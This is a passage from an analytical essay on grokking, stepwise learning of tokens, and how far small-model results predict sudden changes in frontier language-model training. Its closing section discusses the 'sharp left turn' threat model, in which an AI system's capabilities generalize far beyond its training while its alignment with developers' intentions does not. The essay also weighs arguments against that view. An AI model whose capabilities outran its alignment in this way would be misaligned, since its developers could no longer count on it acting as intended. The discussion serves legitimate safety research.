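These results matter for the skeptical argument because many of the runs were well tuned. The researchers varied the amount of data from 1 to 35 billion tokens in one set of 50 runs, and trained 60 models of roughly 400 million to 6 billion weights in another. They searched for near-optimal settings each time and found the same pattern. Each point on these axes is a separate finished model, so a step means that a slightly larger run can predict a token that a slightly smaller one could not. Tuning evidently doesn't remove stepwise learning. But the researchers did not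 look for a gap between performance on training text and held-out text, so the study is evidence of sudden learning but not evidence about grokking itself.

Even a single token's loss can be an average, because predicting the token may take several skills. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) splits each example's change in loss among the directions of movement in the weights along which the loss is most strongly curved. It then groups examples whose loss changed at the same time in the same direction. In a model that adds three-digit numbers, grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves recovered the positions of the digits, and splitting the loss by direction also recovered carrying.

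Skeptics have a good reply to many reports of sudden change, which is that a sharp metric can create a jump. Levi and colleagues and Kumar and colleagues showed this for regression tasks, and Jeffares and van der Schaar note that others have made the same criticism of "emergent" abilities in language models. Suppose a test counts an answer as correct only if all ten of its tokens are right, and errors are independent:

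| Accuracy per token | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 95% | 60% |

The model improves steadily, but its score stays near zero and then shoots up.

The token-level studies mostly avoid this criticism because loss gives partial credit, but they have a milder version of the problem. An S-curve with adjustable height, position and steepness will fit almost anything that falls once and levels off, so a good fit doesn't prove that the fall was sudden. The stronger evidence from Wang and colleagues is that loss on the same tokens fell at similar times in runs with different seeds. Kangaslahti and colleagues define the start of a breakthrough as the point where a curve accelerates most, but every curve has such a point. Their better evidence is that the method identified digit carrying without any labels for it.

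Both sides can be right about the same model. A jump in a benchmark score may come from how the benchmark is scored, while hundreds of real but tiny jumps go unnoticed in the loss. Nobody has shown that these tiny jumps add up to sudden changes in abilities that people care about. If they happen at scattered times, the abilities should change gradually.

### Predicting from outside the region

Experiments on grokking can support predictions about training runs that don't grok, if they measure how grokking depends on training settings. Similarly, an engineer who knows from experiments how the boiling point of water depends on pressure can predict that the water in a sealed pipe at 150 °C and 20 atmospheres is liquid, even though nothing in the pipe boils.

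In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye fitted their formulas on ten moduli from 97 to 139, then predicted that consistent grokking would stop at a modulus of about 168. The 95% interval for that limit was 149 to 193, and all five exceptions they later found lie within it.

The same reasoning applies, roughly, to a language model. Song and Ye measured a capacity of 0.785 bits per weight, which gives the seven billion weights of Olmo 3 7B a capacity of about 5.5 billion bits. Memorizing its 5.93 trillion training tokens would require more than a thousand times that capacity, even at only one bit per token. The model therefore cannot memorize its whole training set, so it cannot grok it as a whole. This conclusion would hold even if the capacity estimate were off by a factor of ten.

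This prediction favors the skeptic's conclusion but contradicts the skeptic's premise. It is informative about a frontier run because the experiments showed how grokking depends on capacity.

For a smaller dataset the calculation is less comfortable. At one bit per token, 100 million tokens of fine-tuning data would fill less than 2% of the same model's capacity, so memorizing them is well within reach. How soon that would happen depends on constants that nobody has measured for text. Besides the memorization formula behind the limit of 168, Song and Ye report another fit, from a different set of runs:

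$$T_{\text{mem}}\approx12.1\,e^{11.1f},$$

where $f$ is again the share of capacity that the data would fill. At $f=0.018$, the formula behind the limit gives about 4 passes over the data and this one about 15. The two fits come from the same kind of network on arithmetic-sized data, and they already disagree almost fourfold.

Less is known about the time to generalize, which is also needed to predict a delay. Song and Ye leave even defining and measuring it for natural text to future work. Their formulas need new constants whenever the training settings change. Tests with different initialization scales and depths were inconclusive, with only five usable comparisons for initialization and two for depth. A phase diagram for language models would be useful, but so far researchers have identified its axes and hardly any of the boundaries between phases.

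### How much a made-to-order delay can tell

It helps to put numbers on the question. Let $H$ be the claim that large training runs often change suddenly, and let $E$ be some piece of evidence. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\text{not }H\mid E)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid\text{not }H)}.$$

The last factor is the likelihood ratio. Evidence supports $H$ only to the extent that it is more likely if $H$ is true than if $H$ is false.

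Now let $E$ be the fact that researchers have produced a long delay in a small model. If large runs often change suddenly ($H$), the chance of $E$ might be 99%. If they don't, it might still be 98%, because Xu and colleagues proved that weakening the weight decay can make the delay in ridge regression arbitrarily long, and their theorem holds however large runs behave. The likelihood ratio is about 1.01, so someone who gave $H$ a 20% chance beforehand should now give it 20.2%.

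Compare that with a different experiment. Suppose someone trained a language model with a published recipe, changed nothing, and looked for a skill that the model applied to its training examples long before it applied it to new ones. Suppose also that such a search would succeed half the time if $H$ is true and 5% of the time if it is false:

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Probability of $H$, starting from 20% |
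|---|---|---|
| A delay produced by choosing the settings | 1.01 | 20.2% |
| A delay found under an unaltered recipe | 10 | 71% |
| A search under that recipe that finds nothing | 0.53 | 12% |

The percentages are invented, but no reasonable choice would make the first row informative, because researchers who can adjust the settings until a delay appears will find one either way. For the same reason, more papers that induce grokking on new kinds of data add little evidence. Xu and colleagues conclude something similar from their theorem, that grokking results from specific training conditions and is not an inherent failure of deep learning.

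The stepwise learning of tokens lies in between. It counts in its favor that it comes from tuned language models. But we would expect small steps in the loss on single tokens fairly often even if broad abilities always improved gradually, so the likelihood ratio for $H$ can't be very large.

### Can, often and will

Grokking supports some claims better than others. The weakest claim is that training metrics can fail to show progress toward later generalization. One network is enough to establish this, however unusual its training settings. In Nanda and colleagues' transformer, the general algorithm was forming for thousands of epochs while held-out loss stayed flat. A flat held-out curve therefore doesn't prove that a frontier model has stopped learning a skill. That conclusion needs a further reason, such as evidence that the run's settings are too far from those that produce grokking.

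Experiments on toy networks, however many, cannot settle whether frontier runs often grok. That requires a sample of runs that resemble frontier runs. The OLMoE study attempts this, but its definition of memorization is too loose for it to count as a clear case. Developers, who have checkpoints that outsiders mostly lack, could get better evidence by recording performance on seen and unseen examples of many specific skills, including rare ones, throughout a run.

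Predicting that a particular run will change suddenly requires knowing its settings, the data it has for the skill, and the constants that relate these to the delay. In small transformers with known settings, a formula fitted to earlier runs can predict the time to generalize to within about 18%. But Nanda and colleagues say they have no general criterion for predicting when a sudden change will happen, and when a tiny model's settings are near the border between generalizing and not, even a change of processor can determine whether it generalizes.

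They see three ways that measurements inside a network might help, though they are only cautiously optimistic about them. Researchers might understand large models well enough to track their circuits directly. They might instead understand only fragments, and use small models as a guide to what the rest is doing, as others have already done with induction heads. Or they might find measures of progress that work on any task without anyone understanding the mechanism. With any of these, researchers could measure a run directly instead of guessing whether it lies in the grokking region.

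### The sharp left turn

Sudden generalization is also part of a worry about AI safety. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Nate Soares (2022) predicts a "sharp left turn", in which AI systems start to work very well in domains far beyond their training. He expects their capabilities to generalize this way but not their alignment, meaning their tendency to act as their developers intend.

Grokking can make a sudden change in a frontier training run sound more plausible. Better tuning would prevent sudden improvement if poor settings were its only cause, but developers cannot count on this because small networks also improve suddenly on unlimited fresh data. However, those networks were learning one narrow rule at a time, while a sudden change across many domains would require many skills to emerge at the same time.

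Dependence on settings also gives some support to the idea that two skills can generalize at different times in one run, because they differ in difficulty and amount of data. But it gives no reason to expect alignment to come second. Alignment could come first if the training data had more varied examples of intended behavior than of some dangerous skill. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* presents the case that alignment generalizes farther than capabilities, and traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much autonomy and supervision AI systems will have. Experiments on weight decay and training fractions don't bear on this disagreement, because they test networks on entries left out of the table they were trained on, whereas Soares is worried about what a system does in situations unlike any in its training.
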